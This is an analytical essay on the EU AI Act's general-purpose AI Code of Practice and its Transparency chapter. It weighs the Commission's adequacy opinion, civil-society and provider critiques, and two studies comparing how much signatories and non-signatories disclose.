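Apertus is unusual in mentioning the Act. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) found that such mentions are very rare on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models. The three researchers, from the University of Passau in Germany, collected the platform's public models, datasets and applications up to 2 September 2026, a month after fines became possible. They searched about 4.2 million description pages, a million discussions and more than 70 million records of changes for the Act's name, abbreviation or number. Two people classified each match by hand and agreed on 96% of them.

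Only 1,394 description pages mentioned the Act, or about one in 3,000. Of these, 1,128 contained statements about compliance or responsibility, typically a sentence or a short paragraph. Most were claims of compliance or instructions to users to comply, and few included an explanation of how. Only nine pages contained a claim that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. Of 41 relevant discussions, 15 contained allegations of violations, but one user started ten of those, and other people reported that user as a spammer in three.

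These numbers are poor evidence of non-compliance. Most of the three million models on the platform probably have no duties under Article 53, because they are too small, too specialised, or lightly modified copies. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The search also missed pages in other languages, gated models such as Apertus 1.5, and any provider that published a training summary without naming the Act.

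Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that some publishers may be relying on the open-source exemption, perhaps wrongly. They say the exemption requires information about training, which Article 53(2) does not require, but their doubt is justified for another reason. A model released without a licence cannot qualify, even if people can download it freely, and an earlier study they cite found that only 37.8% of models on the platform declared a licence in machine-readable form.

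In the discussions, the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators, wrote that they had deprecated both models, partly to prepare for the Act's requirements in 2026.

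## Whether the chapter is adequate, as its supporters and critics see it

The European Commission and the member states consider the Code adequate. Civil society groups think the Transparency chapter requires too little, while some model providers think the Code requires too much. They disagree partly because they apply different tests.

### What the Commission found

On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties in Article 53 began to apply, the Commission published an opinion that the Code is an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance. The AI Board, which has a representative from each member state, agreed in a separate assessment.

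"Adequate" has a narrow meaning here. Article 56(6), as it then stood, required the AI Office and the Board to assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, which mainly means comparing the Code with the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the Commission confirmed that the Code addresses the documentation duties in both sections of Annex XI. Three weeks after the Code came out, nobody could have known whether signatories would keep their commitments or whether their records would prove useful. Those questions are for later monitoring under the same article.

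A critic can accept the opinion and still find the chapter weak, because the Act itself requires little. The opinion is easiest to challenge where the Form omits something Article 53 mentions, such as evaluation results for models without systemic risk.

Supporters also have a practical case, since the annexes list topics but rarely specify how much detail to give, and companies had no harmonised standard to follow in 2025. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the Code as a tool to help companies comply while other bodies develop the technical standards. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls the Code a straightforward way to start.

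Perhaps the best argument for the chapter is that it lets the AI Office get, in confidence, figures that companies refuse to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored AI companies on what they disclose and recorded their reasons for withholding the rest. Google said that exact training compute, combined with details such as the parameter count and architecture, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27 of the Index's 100 indicators. Both companies have signed the chapter, which commits them to record their training compute for the AI Office, and they might not have signed if they had to publish it.

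### What civil society critics want

ODI, the Open Data Institute, is a British non-profit that works on how organisations share and use data. It commented on the chapter three times during drafting and calls the Code an important step forward, but it makes five proposals for future versions and similar laws elsewhere:

- Providers should have to publish their documentation, in terms that researchers, journalists and civil society groups can understand.
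- Specific criteria should replace open text boxes, with separate guidance for small organisations.
- The documentation should be machine-readable, so that regulators and others can collect and compare it.
- Providers should give permanent identifiers for their datasets, name the organisations that curated and annotated the data, and describe the human labour involved.
- Providers should assess a model's likely effects with responsible-AI researchers before deployment and publish the findings.

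Compulsory publication and impact assessments would probably need new legislation. Wan and colleagues point out that the Code encourages public disclosure but could not require it because of the limits of the Act. The Commission could more easily add the other three proposals to a revised Form.

Making the Form machine-readable would probably be the easiest change. An official who wanted to compare 50 models would first have to extract the answers from the Form's Word files. ODI recommends describing the datasets themselves in Croissant, a standard machine-readable format.

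The final Form already covers part of what ODI wants on labour. It includes the methods and resources a provider used to annotate data, an addition that ODI welcomed. But only authorities receive this information, and the provider does not have to name the companies that did the annotation.

ODI also complains that the last round of drafting favoured model providers over other groups. The changes after the March 2025 draft made several of the figures national authorities receive less precise, but they also made the data items more detailed.

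At least one company has shown that publication is feasible. ODI reports that Hugging Face immediately published transparency reports in the Form's format. Hugging Face is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

### What providers object to

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. He objected to the Code as a whole and did not single out the Transparency chapter. xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter, called other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation but named only copyright. The objection most relevant to the Transparency chapter came from Google, which signed the whole Code. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned against requirements that expose trade secrets.

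The charge of going beyond the Act is weak when applied to the Transparency chapter. The chapter's clearest addition to the Act is the 14-day limit for answering downstream providers. The ten-year retention period resembles a rule in Article 54, which requires the EU representatives of foreign providers to keep the documentation for ten years. In a few places, the Form covers less than the Act.

Legal uncertainty is a fairer complaint, because "exceptional circumstances" is undefined and it is unclear whether confidentiality binds downstream providers. But a company that refuses to sign the code faces more uncertainty, because it has to use its own method of compliance, which the Commission may reject.

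The burden on companies is harder to judge. Writing the Form's roughly 3,000 words takes little work compared with training a large model, but collecting the facts from different teams, updating them for each version and answering customers' questions could take much longer. When Wan and colleagues asked companies to report on 100 indicators, one declined because its team was too busy. However, most of this work follows from the Act, so a company cannot avoid much of it by not signing the Code.

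### Whether confidential files can hold providers to account

Critics doubt that a record can hold a company to account if almost nobody sees it. More people can find mistakes in public documents, as the AI Accountability Lab did in the Apertus training summary.

Supporters can reply that the AI Office, unlike public readers, can demand further information and fine a company for a misleading answer. The Office also has new ways to learn that a company's documentation is wrong. According to Mätzler, it has opened a whistleblower tool and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

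These powers are still largely untested. The AI Office has apparently not published a finding on any provider's documentation since its first formal requests in August 2026. Until it does, outsiders have to trust that officials are reading the files critically. The Commission could reduce the need for this trust without revealing trade secrets by publishing how many providers' records it has examined and what was commonly missing.

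### Whether the answers will be specific enough

ODI warns that open text boxes encourage answers with little detail and "transparency washing", in which a company appears open without becoming more accountable. It cites the item on the scope and main characteristics of the training data. A provider could write that its data covers a broad range of subjects and languages, which would be true of almost any large language model.

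The Index's history supports this concern. Its early editions gave credit for any clear description of a model's capabilities, even one as broad as "text generation". The 2025 edition tightened many definitions and gave companies a sample answer for each indicator. The answers became more uniform and addressed the indicators more directly, which Wan and colleagues attribute partly to the samples. The Form also has examples for some items, so the AI Office could probably improve the answers by adding more examples, without rewriting the chapter.

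Companies may also write more in a confidential file than they would in public, since competitors will not read it, but only the AI Office can tell whether they do.

### What signatories and other companies publish

If signing the Code made companies more open, signatories should publish more than other companies. Two studies have made this comparison, with different results.

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, measured how much of the Form's content is already public. They work for Bundesdruckerei, Germany's state-owned security printer, and built the benchmark to help public bodies choose language models. They turned the Form's items for the AI Office into 20 questions and added one on whether the provider had signed the Code. Two people scored 39 models from 13 providers, using only the providers' websites, model cards and technical papers. For each question, a model earned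 two points for clear information, one for partial information and zero for none, so the maximum was 42.

The average was 26.9 points, with large differences between subjects:

| Subject | All 39 models | Signatories' 18 models | Other 21 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model identification | 93.6% | about 96% | about 91% |
| Architecture and properties | 97.0% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Distribution and access | 81.2% | 76.8% | 84.9% |
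| Use and deployment | 54.3% | 63.0% | 46.8% |
| Training and data | 48.4% | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Compute and energy | 11.5% | 5.6% | 16.7% |

(The two approximate figures are calculations from the paper's totals.)

Signatories' models averaged 27.6 points and non-signatories' models 26.3. But every signatory's model received two points on the question about signing, while the others received none. Without that question, signatories' models would average 25.6 out of a maximum of 40, below the others' 26.3.

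The paper's other figures confirm that the totals include these two points. The six subjects in the table add up to an average of 26.0 points. Adding two points for 18 of the 39 models raises that average by 0.9, to the reported 26.9.

A gap of 0.7 points is too small to mean much, especially as the 18 models from signatories all come from Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The other group is more varied and includes both the highest scorer, Apertus 70B with 38 points, and the lowest, Nous Research's fine-tuned version of Mistral's Mixtral, with 18. Companies that fine-tune other developers' models rarely repeat the original information on data and compute, so signatories would probably trail by more if the comparison included only original developers.

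Dalerci and colleagues conclude that signing the Code does not make companies more open about training data or computing costs. Their data cannot establish this, because they compared companies at a single point in time. Several of the signatories' models, such as Google's Gemma 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, also predate the Code, and their providers have until August 2027 to document them.

The study is better evidence of what the Form could add. The researchers found no public information on training energy for 33 of the 39 models, and none on measures against unsuitable data for 20. Signatories have to address both subjects in the Form, so the AI Office should be able to learn much that it could not find online. The Form adds much less on architecture, which nearly every provider already describes.

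### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Index covers more subjects than the Form, including data workers' conditions, how people use a model, and whistleblower protection. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on their flagship models, with one point for each of 100 indicators. The average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024.

Much of the fall comes from changes in the Index itself. The later edition introduced 55 indicators and left only nine unchanged. It also added four companies, all of which finished in the bottom half. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by only about six points, to 49, according to a calculation from the published scores.

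Some companies did become less open. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024, but neither in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Both changes support ODI's view that encouragement alone will not get documentation published.

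Signatories of the Code scored 11.2 points higher on average than other companies. Wan and colleagues counted xAI as a signatory, but it did not sign the Transparency chapter. Moving it to the other group widens the gap to about 19 points:

| Transparency chapter | Companies and scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | IBM 95, Writer 72, Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Mistral 18 | 49.4 |
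| Did not sign | AI21 Labs 66, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 30.5 |

IBM and Writer account for much of this lead. The other five signatories average 35.8. Signatories were also more likely to write their own reports for the Index. Five of the seven did, compared with two of the six other companies. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled, partly because they could reveal unpublished facts.

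### Why the two studies differ

The studies disagree mainly because they include different signatories. IBM, Writer, Anthropic and Amazon are in the Index but not in the German study. Google, Mistral and OpenAI are in both and average only 31.3 in the Index, almost the same as the companies that did not sign. Microsoft, the fourth signatory in the German study, declined to take part in the Index.

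The other companies differ too. The Index excludes academic and non-profit developers, so Apertus, the German study's highest scorer, does not appear in it.

The studies largely agree on the type of information disclosed. Signatories' lead in the Index comes mostly from subjects such as usage policies, and use was also their strongest area relative to other companies in the German study. Dalerci and colleagues suggest that this is because companies that sell access to their models need such policies to control how customers use the models. Both studies found that training data and compute were among the least disclosed subjects.

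Rishi Bommasani, one of the Transparency chapter's two authors, also leads the Index, as the paper discloses, so he has an interest in how signatories compare with other companies. But he and his colleagues do not attribute the gap to the Code. They believe it had not yet influenced the scores, because it came out midway through their work. The companies had chosen their flagship models in May 2025, two months before the Code was published. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and companies could contest the results.

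Neither study can show whether signatories are keeping their commitments, because both measure public disclosure, which the chapter does not require. A company could complete every item in the Form thoroughly, give it to the AI Office and earn no points in either study beyond the two for signing. A company that publishes a great deal could also score well while ignoring questions from downstream providers.

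The December 2025 edition of the Index appears to be the latest. Wan and colleagues expect future scores to rise because the Act requires companies to publish a summary of their training content. This requirement applies whether or not they have signed the Code, so a higher average score would be weak evidence that the Transparency chapter is working.
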